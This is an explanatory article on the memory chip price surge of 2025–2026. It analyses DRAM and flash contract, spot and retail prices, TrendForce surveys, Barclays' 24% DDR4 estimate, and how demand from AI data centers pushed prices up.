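# The Memory Chip Price Surge of October 2026 and AI's Part in It

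## What memory chips are, who makes them and how they are priced

The memory chip price surge is a steep rise, under way since 2025, in the price of the chips that computers, phones and servers use to hold data. In October 2026, TechRadar's *RAM is getting pricier than ever* cited an estimate by the bank Barclays that the price large buyers pay for DDR4, an older type of memory, had risen 24% in three months. The same month, Tom's Hardware's *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $450* listed the cheapest 32-gigabyte kit of DDR5-6000, a popular newer type, at $449.97. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, also gave the usual explanation that month, that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which dominate the industry, had diverted factory capacity to memory and storage for AI data centers.

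These reports concern two different products at two different points of sale, and the explanation turns on a further product that no shopper buys.

### Kinds of memory

A computer keeps the data it is working on in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). A DRAM chip stores each bit, a single 0 or 1, as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to keep rewriting its data, and it loses the data when the power goes off. NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, phones and memory cards, is slower but keeps its data without power, so it is used for long-term storage. Flash prices have risen too. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, recorded a 14.7% rise in the price of one common type in a single week in early March 2026 (*Memory Spot Price Update*, 2026).

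DDR4 and DDR5 are successive standards for the DRAM in PCs and servers, while phones use a low-power type called LPDDR. DDR5 is faster than DDR4. The 6000 in "DDR5-6000" means 6,000 million transfers a second, compared with 3,200 million for the faster standard grades of DDR4. DDR5 modules do not fit DDR4 slots, or the reverse, so the owner of a DDR4 machine cannot avoid a DDR4 shortage by buying DDR5. Makers were already switching production lines from DDR4 to DDR5 when the data-center boom arrived, and the switch itself held back supply, as Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* points out.

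High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM in a different package. Makers thin the chips and stack as many as 12 of them, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that climateerinvest (2026) reposted, and the stack sits beside the AI processor. Each of the newest AI processors from NVIDIA, the leading designer of such chips, exchanges data with its 288GB of HBM at 19.2 terabytes a second. The low-power DRAM attached to NVIDIA's newest central processor (CPU) manages up to 1.2 terabytes a second, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Inference Needs A Mix-And-Match Memory Strategy*, which makes HBM 16 times as fast. HBM is also very expensive. An industry source in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Best DRAMs For Artificial Intelligence* had seen no planned use of it outside the data center, even in high-end cars. HBM therefore affects the price of a PC kit mainly by competing for factory capacity,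 because both products are made from the same silicon wafers.

AI servers need ordinary memory as well, and a great deal of it. The reason lies in what a model has to keep at hand while it answers questions, which TrendForce's *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (2026) sets out in two formulas. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, take up:

parameters × bytes per parameter

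A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each thus fills 1,000GB, or one terabyte (TB), and that amount stays fixed. On top of it comes the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that spares the model from reprocessing the whole conversation for every new word. Its size in bytes is:

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × sequence length × batch × bytes per number

The model's design sets the number of layers, the number of heads and the head dimension. Sequence length is the length of the conversation, and batch is the number of conversations the server handles at once. Doubling either doubles the cache. When the HBM is full, the server can discard part of the cache and recompute it later, which is slow and costly, or move the less active part to the CPU's ordinary DRAM and to flash drives. AI agents also add to memory demand because CPUs handle their planning, software tool calls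 and data transfers. TrendForce expects the ratio of CPU to AI-processor work in such systems to go from 1:4 or 1:8 to about 1:1, and every extra CPU needs its own DRAM.

AI servers can hold more conventional DRAM than HBM. NVIDIA's DGX B300, an eight-processor server, has 2.3TB of HBM and 2TB of ordinary system memory, expandable to 4TB. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) lists a server with the same eight processors and slots for up to 8TB of DDR5. NVIDIA's newest system, a full rack with 72 AI processors, is specified with 20.7TB of HBM and up to 54TB of LPDDR, the phone type. TrendForce found that NVIDIA has since decided to halve the LPDDR on the rack's modules because memory makers' preliminary plans for 2027 allotted it too little, but even 27TB would exceed the rack's HBM. Fortune (2026) put the total at roughly eight to ten times the DRAM of a traditional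 server.

Demand from data centers diverts wafers from ordinary memory, but this usual explanation covers only part of AI's effect. Data centers also buy ordinary memory, competing with PC and phone makers.

### Gigabits and gigabytes

Makers give chip capacity in gigabits (Gb), while shops give module capacity in gigabytes (GB), each equal to eight gigabits. A 32GB kit therefore holds 256 gigabits, or sixteen 16Gb chips, usually on two modules with eight chips each. The capital B matters in price lists because the same number can appear with either unit. The list in DRAMeXchange's *FAQ* includes both a 16Gb DDR5 chip and a 16GB DDR5 module, which holds eight times as much memory.

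### Three makers and slow factories

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make about 90% of the world's DRAM, according to Engadget. Market trackers put their combined share of revenue slightly lower. For the third quarter of 2026, TrendForce put Samsung at 37.8%, SK Hynix at 28.7% and Micron at 20.6%, or 87.1% together, as reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Counterpoint Research put the three at 88%, with the Chinese maker CXMT fourth at 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

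The three companies' shares in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* add up to 94% for the second quarter of 2025 and 87% for the same quarter of 2026. CXMT's share rose from 4% to 10% over that period. Most of the remainder belongs to small Taiwanese firms such as Nanya and Winbond, which concentrate on older types of memory.

New supply takes years to arrive. When Micron began building its factory in Boise, Idaho, in October 2023, it planned to produce the first DRAM there in 2026. By June 2026 the target for the first wafers had slipped to mid-2027, according to Construction Owners' *Micron’s Boise Megaproject Accelerates as First Chip Fab Nears Equipment Installation* (2026). That is more than three and a half years after construction began, and a factory then needs more time to reach full output. Micron's second Idaho factory should follow in late 2028 and its first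 in New York in 2030, according to W.Media's *Micron begins vertical construction at Clay fab ahead of schedule*. Tom's Hardware reported that the New York factory will cost around $20 billion.

Demand for memory can change within months, but new factories take years to open. This mismatch is the usual explanation for the industry's swings between boom and glut. When memory is short, prices rise and every maker has a reason to build. The new factories often open around the same time, and by then demand may have cooled. A company that has already spent billions on a plant is better off running it and selling cheaply than leaving it idle, so prices can fall a long way. Semiconductor Digest describes 30 years of these swings. The DRAM market shrank by 37% in 2019, grew by 42% in 2021 and was heading for an 18% fall in 2022.

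A severe glut followed. In the first quarter of 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* (2025), and conditions returned to normal only in 2024. Less than a year before the glut, memory companies had said that better discipline and new customers, including cloud services, would tame the cycle (Fortune, 2023). That history is a reason for caution about The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market*, which declared the old cycle broken in August 2026, though it also warned of a historic crash if AI demand disappoints. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) calls the current shortage a once-in-four-decades event but still refers to the "inevitability" of memory cycles.

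Despite the swings, memory prices fell over the long run. For decades, buyers got more memory for the same money almost every year, so a kit that costs several times what it did a year earlier breaks sharply with that trend.

### Contract, spot and retail prices

A Samsung 16Gb DDR5 chip starts as one of many identical rectangles on a wafer. Samsung cuts up the wafer, then tests and packages the chips. Most of these chips go to large buyers such as PC makers, phone brands and cloud providers. The contract price is the price Samsung and a buyer agree on for a set quantity over a coming period, usually a month or a quarter.

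Outsiders learn contract prices only from surveys. DRAMeXchange, the division of TrendForce that publishes the best-known ones, asks PC makers what they paid and memory makers what they charged. Because individual deals are confidential, it publishes only a high, a low and an average, once a month for PC memory, according to its *Price Information Center*. It also leaves out special deals between memory makers and a few strategic customers, so its figures can miss what the largest buyers pay. Contract prices affect laptop buyers indirectly and after a delay. Tom's Hardware noted in October that price rises were reaching ready-built PCs more slowly than memory sold separately.

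The chip might go instead to a module maker such as Kingston or ADATA, which solders memory chips onto the small circuit boards that plug into a computer. Big module makers also negotiate directly with Samsung, but when they have too few chips or too many, they trade through brokers and distributors. The spot price is the price for immediate delivery in this secondary market. DRAMeXchange updates it three times a day, mostly from actual trades. The market is small, taking 5–10% of DRAM output by an older DRAMeXchange estimate. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that long-term agreements are making large buyers less dependent on spot purchases, so the share may now be smaller.

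The module maker puts eight of the chips on each module, boxes two modules as a 32GB kit and sells it to a distributor or a shop. The retail price, which the shopper pays, has to cover the chips, circuit board, assembly, shipping and each company's margin. The module maker may have bought the chips months earlier at a different price. Micron used to shorten this supply chain by selling to consumers itself, but it stopped in 2025, Engadget reports.

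The three prices can move apart because different people set them at different times. A contract price holds until the next negotiation, while a spot price can change with the day's news. Spot prices are normally higher than contract prices in a shortage, but they fall below them in a glut as sellers get rid of excess stock, sometimes at a loss.

Spot and contract prices can even move in opposite directions. In July 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chip-making materials to South Korea, and nervous traders pushed spot prices up by 24% on average within the month. Over the same month, the contract price of a mainstream 8GB DDR4 module fell 10.5%, from $28.50 to $25.50. According to TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019), the split occurred because makers held three to five months of unsold chips, the contract market was more than 90% of the total, and hardly anyone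 was trading at the higher spot quotes.

Prices can also diverge oddly within the spot market. In one weekly update, TrendForce found that because sellers were holding chips back, loose DRAM chips were quoted well above finished modules of the same capacity, which come with the chips already soldered to a board.

The October 2026 figures can't be used to confirm each other, because the 24% is a change in a contract price, while the $449.97 is a retail price for a different generation of memory.

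### The surge from early 2025 to October 2026

At the start of 2025 memory was getting cheaper. PC makers were running down their stocks, Chinese factories were producing more DDR4, and TrendForce expected contract prices to fall, as I-Connect007's *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board* reported. The trend reversed around the middle of the year, and TechRadar dates the crisis from July. By November the makers had almost nothing left in stock, and TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) described cloud providers as relatively relaxed about cost, which forced other buyers to raise their offers. Prices rose fastest around the turn of the year. Cloud providers were by then ordering memory for general-purpose servers as well as AI servers, and TrendForce forecast that the rise would speed up further in early 2026, according to Evertiq's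 *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). Contract prices were still climbing sharply in the second quarter, with makers' inventories at historic lows, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). They kept rising through the summer and reached records in October, but TrendForce expected smaller increases for the last quarter of the year, partly because PC and phone makers were close to the most they could afford.

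## Contract price surveys: the 24% rise in DDR4

The 24% rise in DDR4 prices over three months is an estimate by one bank, Barclays, and most readers saw it third hand. Barclays published it in a report on memory supply, and an X account called 456X posted a summary on October 11, 2026. The hardware site Wccftech reported on the post, and TechRadar took the figure from Wccftech, along with Barclays' estimate of a 20% rise for DDR5 over the same period. Financiarul (2026), a Romanian business site that reproduces the post, and *Память DDR4 дорожает быстрее памяти DDR5* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, both give Barclays' estimates of the latest one-month rises, which are 4% for DDR4 and 3% for DDR5.

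They are also contract prices, so a shopper comparing DDR4 kits in October would have seen some other change, perhaps larger and perhaps smaller.

TechRadar, Financiarul and iXBT do not name the survey behind Barclays' figures. DRAMeXchange's is the most likely source, because its published prices match two of the bank's numbers almost exactly. Anyone can therefore check the 24% against those prices.

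### What the survey measures

DRAMeXchange counts a price only once a buyer and a seller have agreed on it. Its analysts also consider where the companies expect prices to go, and check the survey answers against their own observation of the market. The result is a fairly coarse expert estimate. Since June 2026, every average for the most-quoted chip has been a multiple of 50 cents, about 2% of its price, so small monthly changes don't mean much.

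That chip is an 8-gigabit DDR4 part for PCs, and news reports often treat its price as the price of DRAM in general. On October 30, 2026, TrendForce (2026) listed it at an average of $27.50, with a low of $25 and a high of $36. The high was 44% above the low, a bigger gap than the chip's price rise since June. The average is close to the low, so most prices in the sample were probably near $25, with a few buyers paying far more. DRAMeXchange defines the average as the average of all prices and mentions no weighting by quantity.

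The same list includes finished laptop modules, whose prices are a better guide to PC makers' costs than the price of a loose chip. An 8GB DDR4 module holds eight 8Gb chips. At $27.50 each, those chips would cost $220, but the module averaged $170, about 23% less, with the circuit board included. One likely reason is that the largest PC makers buy modules in bulk and bargain hard, although TrendForce doesn't publish the volumes needed to check this.

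Chip and module prices also rose at different rates. In October the 8Gb DDR4 chip gained 5.8%, while the 8GB DDR4 laptop module gained 14.9% and its DDR5 equivalent 24.1%. The timing of negotiations may explain much of the gap. If PC makers fix module prices for a quarter at a time, the whole quarter's increase appears in October, the first month of the quarter.

Counterpoint Research's average price for all types of DRAM sold provides a second check. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) gives that average as $1.90 per gigabit for the third quarter of 2026. The 8Gb DDR4 chip that makes the headlines cost $26 in September, or $3.25 per gigabit, so it is expensive compared with the average gigabit sold that quarter, which cost a little under 60% as much.

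Some of the difference must come from the mix of products, but the special deals missing from the survey probably matter too. MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026) cites a TrendForce estimate that price limits in long-term agreements now cover almost half of the memory bought. The survey average is therefore a better guide to what an ordinary PC maker pays than to what a large cloud provider does.

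### Which three months the 24% covers

South Korean and Chinese press reports give DRAMeXchange's monthly average prices for the 8Gb DDR4 chip. The broadcaster SBS (2026) reported the prices for June and July 2026, and the newspaper 세계일보 (Segye Ilbo, 2026) reported August's. *10月DRAM价格再创新高* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, gives those for September and October. HeadTopics' *AI 수요에도 D램 상승세 둔화, 낸드 23개월 만에 하락 전환* (2026), a summary of a South Korean newspaper report, gives November's. The three-month changes below are calculated from these prices.

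| Month (2026) | Average price | Change in one month | Change in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | $21.00 | | |
| July | $24.00 | +14.3% | |
| August | $25.00 | +4.2% | |
| September | $26.00 | +4.0% | +23.8% |
| October | $27.50 | +5.8% | +14.6% |
| November | $28.00 | +1.8% | +12.0% |

The price rose from $21 in June to $26 in September, an increase of 23.8%, which rounds to 24%. September's one-month rise was 4.0%, which matches Barclays' figure of 4%. Reading the period as July to October would give 14.6% over three months and 5.8% over one, neither of which matches.

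Financiarul describes the 24% as the rise from August to October, but the publication dates also suggest that it covers the third quarter, July through September. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) lists the September contract prices under September 30 and the October ones under October 30. DRAMeXchange had not yet published an October average when 456X posted on October 11.

This is an inference, since Barclays may have used its own data. TrendForce's quarterly estimates give it some support. In August, when most memory makers and PC companies had finished negotiating, TrendForce raised its forecast for the third-quarter increase in PC memory contract prices to 18–23%, according to Segye Ilbo. Barclays' 20% for DDR5 is within that range, and its 24% for DDR4 is just above it.

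If the inference is right, the headline figure was accurate but out of date by the time it circulated in October. Three dollars of the five-dollar increase came in July. By October the chip's price was rising by about 4% to 6% a month, and in November it rose by 50 cents, the smallest increase in the table.

The slowdown was uneven. October's rise was larger than August's or September's, and PC makers still faced steep increases in module prices that month. Even so, the two DDR4 laptop modules on TrendForce's list rose 13% and 15% in October. If those are increases for a full quarter, they are smaller than the 18–23% of the quarter before. The 8GB DDR5 module, which rose 24%, is an exception.

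### From $1.65 to $28

The price rise in the third quarter of 2026 was fairly mild and came late in a much longer climb. The 8Gb DDR4 chip averaged $1.65 in April 2025. By October 2025 it cost $7, according to ZDNet Korea (2025). It tripled to $21 by June 2026 and reached $28 in November, 17 times its April 2025 price.

The DDR4 contract price rose fastest in percentage terms at the start. The average increase was about 27% a month between April and October 2025, about 15% a month from then until June 2026, and about 6% a month from June to November. Part of the slowdown is a base effect, since an extra dollar is a 14% rise on a $7 chip but only a 4% rise on a $26 one. But the increases also shrank in dollars, from $1.75 a month in the middle period to $1.40 in the last.

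Figures like "17 times" depend heavily on the starting point. DRAMeXchange's series for this chip began in June 2016 at $2.90, far above the April 2025 price. The November price is a little under ten times the 2016 price. The price was even lower in March 2025, at about $1.35, judging by the 22% rise ZDNet Korea reports for April.

The price of the DDR4 chip rose in 18 of the 19 months from April 2025 to October 2026, though press coverage has reported 19 straight monthly rises for DRAM. SBS and Segye Ilbo both report 11 consecutive increases through February 2026, then a flat March. The increases resumed in April and continued into November. Evertiq's *Limited capacity and order shifts push consumer DRAM prices higher* (2026) reports that other chips did become more expensive that March. The average price of a smaller, 4-gigabit DDR4 chip rose more than 20%, and types older than DDR4 rose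 20–40%.

TechRadar, citing Fortune, put the contract price of a 16Gb DDR5 chip at $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, 5.5 times as much in 11 months. The price of the 8Gb DDR4 chip rose less over the same period, from $7 to $26, or 3.7 times as much.

DDR5 rose more than DDR4 over most of the year, although the October headlines suggested the opposite. DDR5 started from a lower price per gigabit, the fairer measure because the two chips differ in size. In October 2025 DDR4 cost about 88 cents per gigabit and DDR5 about 54 cents. The older, slower memory was 61% more expensive because its price had already quadrupled since April. By September 2026 DDR5 had nearly caught up, at $3.00 per gigabit to DDR4's $3.25, a gap of 8%. In the third quarter DDR4 again rose faster than DDR5, which *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices* (Han, 2026) linked to a shortage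 of storage drives for data centers.

### TrendForce's quarterly figures

The price of a single chip is a narrow basis for judging a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. TrendForce also estimates the quarterly change in contract prices for whole categories of memory. Its broadest DRAM category without HBM is conventional DRAM, which covers memory for PCs, servers, phones, graphics cards and consumer electronics. News reports often quote the PC DRAM figure as if it covered the whole category.

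Forecasts cause even more confusion. TrendForce publishes one around the start of each quarter, often revises it during negotiations, and reports the result afterwards. People quote all of these figures as "the price rise" for the quarter.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM, forecast | Conventional DRAM, outcome | PC DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13%, then 18–23% | 45–50% | 38–43% |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60%, then 90–95% | 93–98% | 105–110% (forecast) |
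| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | – | 45–50% |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | – | 15–20%, then 18–23% (forecasts) |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | – | 13–18% (forecast) |

TrendForce's forecasts for the fourth quarter of 2025 were far too low. It first predicted that conventional DRAM prices would rise 8–13%. Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) reported that in late October, a third of the way through the quarter, TrendForce raised the range to 18–23% and said a further increase was likely. Prices actually rose 45–50%, according to Evertiq, so treating the first forecast as a measurement would have understated the rise by about four-fifths.

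The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the following quarter. On February 2, TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised the forecast increase in conventional DRAM contract prices from 55–60% to 90–95%. Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026) reported in June that prices had risen 93–98%, roughly doubling in three months.

PC memory prices rose 38–43% in the last quarter of 2025, less than server memory prices, which rose 53–58%. PC sales then exceeded expectations, and stocks shrank even at large PC makers with guaranteed supplies. For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce forecast record increases of 105–110% for PC memory and 88–93% for server memory, according to Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026). PC memory prices then rose 45–50% in the second quarter, when the forecast for conventional DRAM as a whole was 58–63%.

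The second-quarter forecast for conventional DRAM looks about right. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *TrendForce：第2季DRAM產業營收季增59.5% 供給擴張仍不及需求成長* (2026) that industry revenue grew 59.5% that quarter while the amount of memory shipped grew only slightly. Nearly all of the growth must therefore have come from higher prices. Revenue includes HBM, so the comparison is only approximate.

Price growth slowed sharply in the summer. TrendForce forecast a rise of 13–18% for the third quarter, about a quarter of the spring pace. DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to already high prices and to PC and phone makers reaching the limit of what they could afford. Supply had not caught up, and TrendForce still described the market as extremely tight. Revenue then grew 24.5% in the third quarter, which suggests that the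 forecast was not too high, although higher HBM prices account for some of that growth.

Contract prices are forecast to rise 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 13–18% for PC memory in the last quarter of 2026. Some makers had asked PC customers for increases of 15–20%, but the buyers resisted and large deals stalled, according to 财联社. In early December, TrendForce commented alongside the price list that PC contract prices had "edged up" and that "momentum is fading".

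### One multiple for the year

Percentages from successive quarters can't simply be added, because each one applies to a price that has already gone up. They have to be multiplied. Taking the midpoint of each range for conventional DRAM, from the last quarter of 2025 through the third quarter of 2026, gives:

1.475 × 1.955 × 1.605 × 1.155 ≈ 5.3

By this estimate, conventional DRAM cost about 5.3 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, a rise of about 430%. Adding the four percentages instead of compounding them would give only 219%. The multiple is 5.0 using the bottom of every TrendForce range and 5.7 using the top, so the width of the ranges makes little difference. The last two factors are forecasts, which adds more uncertainty than the ranges do.

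The result for PC memory is almost the same: its midpoints for the same four quarters, two of which are again forecasts, multiply to 5.2. This is close to the DDR5 chip's 5.5 times between October 2025 and September 2026. It is well above the 8Gb DDR4 chip's 4.1 times between September 2025 and September 2026, because so much of the DDR4 chip's rise had come earlier.

All of those numbers come from TrendForce or its own division, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. Samsung's prices are a better check. Fortune reported that Samsung put its first-quarter increase at 90%. Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Is Increasing LPDDR And Commodity DRAM Prices By Over 20%*, gave increases of 50–60% for the second quarter and more than 20% for the third. Compounded, these increases multiply prices by about 3.5 over the first three quarters of 2026, compared with 3.6 using TrendForce's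 midpoints.

The yearly multiple falls to about 4.1 when the window moves forward by one quarter, because the 10–15% rise forecast for late 2026 replaces the 45–50% rise of late 2025. Prices would still be rising, and would end 2026 about six times as high as in the third quarter of 2025.

### Why other published figures differ

Reports on the surge also give increases of about 80%, 40% or 20%. Most of these are compatible with TrendForce's figures, given what each one includes.

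Several figures near 80% refer to the first quarter of 2026 and to a different mix of products. Bug.hr's *Od Q4 2025 cijene memorije porasle su za 90%* (2026) reported Counterpoint Research's figure of 80–90% for that quarter, which covered memory of all kinds, including flash and some HBM. TrendForce's figure for consumer DRAM, the kind in televisions and set-top boxes, was 75–80%. Its forecast for conventional DRAM and HBM combined was 80–85%, with HBM lowering the average because its price was rising much more slowly. For the last quarter of 2026, TrendForce expects HBM to raise the average instead, with an increase of 15–20% including HBM and 10–15% without it.

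A figure of about 40% may be the rise in a company's average selling price, which is its revenue divided by the amount of memory it shipped. That average depends on what the company sells and when it signed its contracts, so it need not match a survey of contract prices. In the last quarter of 2025, TrendForce put the rise in conventional DRAM contract prices at 45–50%, while average selling prices rose by about 40% at Samsung, around 25% at SK Hynix and 17% at Micron. HBM, whose contract prices moved less, made up a larger share of SK Hynix's sales. Micron had negotiated earlier than its Korean rivals and so locked in lower prices.

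Most of the figures around 20% are for the third quarter of 2026, including Barclays' 20% for DDR5, TrendForce's 18–23% for PC memory and Samsung's increase of more than 20%. These three agree fairly well, but they would seem to contradict the first quarter's 93–98% if the quarters were not given.

Asking prices also cause confusion, because they appear weeks before settled prices and make stronger headlines. Li's *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (2026) reports that in early July chip makers were signalling third-quarter increases of around 30%, and more for server modules. TrendForce's forecast for server memory, published two days later, was 13–18%, because long-term agreements limited what makers could charge some American cloud providers (DRAMeXchange, *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases*, 2026).

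### Flash prices turned first

NAND flash prices also rose steeply, though less than DRAM prices, and the best-known NAND contract price was the first to fall. DRAMeXchange's usual benchmark is a 128Gb MLC chip, which stores two bits in each memory cell and is used in memory cards and USB sticks. Its price rose 14-fold, from $2.20 in January 2025 to $30.60 in September 2026, rising in each of those 21 months. It barely changed in October, at $30.61, then fell 8% to $28.20 in November, its first decline in 23 months.

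MLC is an old technology, though, and its price is a poor guide to the price of flash in a new laptop or data center. TrendForce attributed the November fall to customers who had switched away from MLC after its long run of price increases. Some moved to SLC, which stores one bit per cell, and others to TLC, which stores three and costs less for the same capacity. SLC prices still rose 5–10% in October on demand from makers of cars, industrial equipment and satellites.

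Across all types of flash, contract prices were still rising at the end of 2026, but more slowly than TrendForce had expected. At the end of September, it forecast a fourth-quarter increase of 15–20%. It later cut that to 8–13%, according to TechRadar's *NAND prices could finally be set to fall* (2026). A year earlier, TrendForce had only revised its memory forecasts upward.

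## Spot prices: a fast signal from a small market

DRAM spot prices began falling in November 2026 while contract prices were still edging up. The price of an 8Gb DDR4 chip fell from about $46.80 at the start of the month to $42.71 on November 27. Spot prices had already fallen once during the surge, in the spring of 2026. Contract prices kept climbing that time, and by the summer spot prices were setting new highs.

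### Who trades, and why prices move early

Most spot trades are between distributors, according to *DDR5 현물가격 '1% 하락', 또 'AI 고점론'…삼성·SK하이닉스 수요 위축되나* by the South Korean journalist 이. The distributors trade chips that manufacturers bought but didn't use, along with middlemen's stock. Some buyers are speculators hoping to resell at a higher price. Memory makers supply almost nothing to this market during a shortage. TrendForce's *China’s DDR5 Price Drop Driven by Secondary-Market Modules* (2026) cites one analyst's estimate that spot trade makes up only 1–5% of the DRAM market.

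The spot market matters more to module makers because, as 隋 explains in *被問明年記憶體還漲？*, spot prices directly affect what most of them pay for chips. It is therefore one way a shortage reaches the shops.

Spot prices move early because traders hold stock, have to guess what it will be worth next month, and can change their quotes at any time. 이 writes that in past downturns spot prices fell first and contract prices followed a few months later.

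In the autumn of 2025, for example, spot prices correctly signaled that contract prices would rise, though they exaggerated the size of the increase. Sims reports in *AI boom drives record 172% surge in DRAM prices* that the highest daily quote for a 16Gb DDR5 chip rose from $20 to $33 in little over a week. Between the start of September and November 18, 2025, the average spot price of that chip quadrupled and that of the 8Gb DDR4 chip rose 158%. TrendForce wrote that week that the spot market was "not the best indicator" of price trends, but its own first forecast for that quarter was far too low.

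### Prices with few sales behind them

TrendForce gave its warning because buyers could no longer keep up and the number of trades was shrinking. When an average is based on a handful of deals, even a large move may be weak evidence about demand.

This happened repeatedly in 2026. TrendForce found that the price of the 8Gb DDR4 chip rose 3.7% in a week in late May, when most of the people asking for quotes were only testing the market. The price rose slightly again in late June, although buyers were mostly unwilling to pay the higher quotes. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) described a similar standoff in July, with suppliers holding chips back and buyers refusing to buy at rising prices. In early September, TrendForce recorded a 1.8% weekly rise for the 8Gb chip, to $45.36, when only certain branded 16Gb DDR4 chips were attracting real orders.

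The rise in the chip's price over the summer therefore partly reflected higher asking prices. Some of the decline in November may have reversed increases that few buyers had paid.

### The fall of spring 2026

Reports put the spring price drop at about 5% for DDR4 and nearly 30% for DDR5. Most of the difference arises because one figure is for loose chips and the other is for finished kits.

The original report, DIGITIMES's *DDR4 16Gb spot price falls after 2,200% surge as memory market polarizes*, was published on April 2, 2026, so the fall it describes took place in March. The spot price of a 16Gb DDR4 chip had dropped about 5% in a month, to $74.10. PC Gamer's *RAM spot prices are down by 5%* reported a similar percentage fall for the 16Gb DDR5 chip, to $37.20. Tom's Hardware's *After jumping 2,200% over the last twelve months, DDR4 spot prices fall* reported that 32GB DDR5 kits fell 27%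 in Chinese sales channels and that some kits on Amazon fell by as much as 30%. Kundu's *DDR5 prices drop nearly 30%* put the kit figure for DDR5 beside the chip figure for DDR4, which made DDR5 appear to have fallen six times as far.

Tom's Hardware and Kundu also both list a "16GB" DDR4 chip at $74.10, but the unit should be gigabits. A 16GB module needs eight such chips, which would have cost about $593, so anyone who took the reports literally would have thought DDR4 cost an eighth of its actual price. Kundu adds that both DDR4 and DDR5 were trading at roughly 20 times their early-2025 prices. That is about right for the DDR4 chip, which had cost $3.20 a year before, but the DDR5 chip had risen about sevenfold, from $5.30 to $37.20.

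According to TrendForce's industry sources, much of the memory that traders in Shenzhen's electronics market were selling at a 30% discount came from decommissioned servers, while modules with original chips held their price. Some new modules did get cheaper, though. On Chinese shopping sites, the price of a 16GB DDR5 module fell 23%, from about 1,300 yuan in January and February to about 1,000 yuan at the end of March.

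Prices for branded DDR4 chips fell slowly and only slightly. TrendForce's average for the 8Gb chip slipped from $34.10 in mid-March to a low of $32.00 in May, about 6%. Han's *China curbs memory speculation; DDR4 spot slides, contract prices surge* reports that DDR4 spot prices fell more than 20% over a quarter. That figure may include other products, since some DDR4 modules in China lost 25% in a single week.

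### Stock sales and TurboQuant

DIGITIMES gave two causes. Distributors had stockpiled chips during the rally and began selling them when smaller module makers could no longer pass on higher costs. Then in late March Google announced TurboQuant, a method for compressing the KV cache, where a language model stores intermediate results. Google said it could shrink the cache by a factor of at least six. Some people holding chips sold them because they feared data centers would need less memory.

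The evidence for the first cause is much better. In early April, TrendForce found spot traders selling part of their stock to take profits and raise cash. A week earlier, TrendForce had reported that module makers were buying only small lots, and only at prices well below the market.

TurboQuant fits the timing less well, because spot and retail prices for PC memory had been easing since February or March, before the announcement. The analyst behind Richard's Research Blog, quoted by TrendForce, also argued that a technique for AI data centers has little bearing on the price of a PC module. The price of the 8Gb DDR4 chip fell only 0.12% in the last week of March, less than in the week before. Some Shenzhen traders did cut the price of a 32GB module by a sixth to a third within about a week, so the news may have led people who already wanted to sell to do so sooner.

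Another reason for spot prices to stall was that they had run far ahead of contract prices. PC makers had settled most first-quarter prices in January and February, and the 8Gb DDR4 contract price stayed at about $13 in March, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM pauses after rally as NAND extends gains, Q2 rebound expected* (2026). With the same chip at $34 on the spot market and contract prices flat, TrendForce thought there was little to push spot prices higher.

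The large buyers kept signing long-term agreements, which suggests they did not expect demand to collapse soon. The 8Gb DDR4 contract price rose from $13 to $21 by June.

The surge resumed within about two months of the spring fall in spot prices, and DDR5 recovered first. By May, buyers were raising their bids for DDR5 to fill urgent orders, while DDR4 prices were still falling slowly. DDR4 then rose too, and by June 9 the 8Gb chip cost $35.90, more than in March. TrendForce found DDR4 so scarce and expensive by then that some buyers were switching to DDR3, the generation before it. In July, DDR5 modules reached record spot prices as AI and server customers bought up the available supply, according to *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs* (Han, 2026).

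### From October's rise to November's fall

Spot prices were still rising faster than contract prices in early autumn. Barclays' October note put the latest one-month rise in DDR5 prices at 8% on the spot market and 3% in contracts, Financiarul reported.

After the US midterm elections in early November, traders began to worry that data center construction would slow. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress and the governorships of Texas and Georgia, where companies plan many data centers. The 16Gb DDR5 chip fell 0.27% on November 4 and 1.09% on November 5, to $60.67. Chip stocks fell much more on the same worry. An index of US semiconductor shares lost 12.2% on November 5, and Micron lost 17.5%. People in the chip industry said that the spot decline reflected fear and that demand had not changed. They have an interest in that view, but DDR5 prices over the following weeks support it.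 The chip was at $60.83 on November 24 and $60.33 on November 27, close to its November 5 price.

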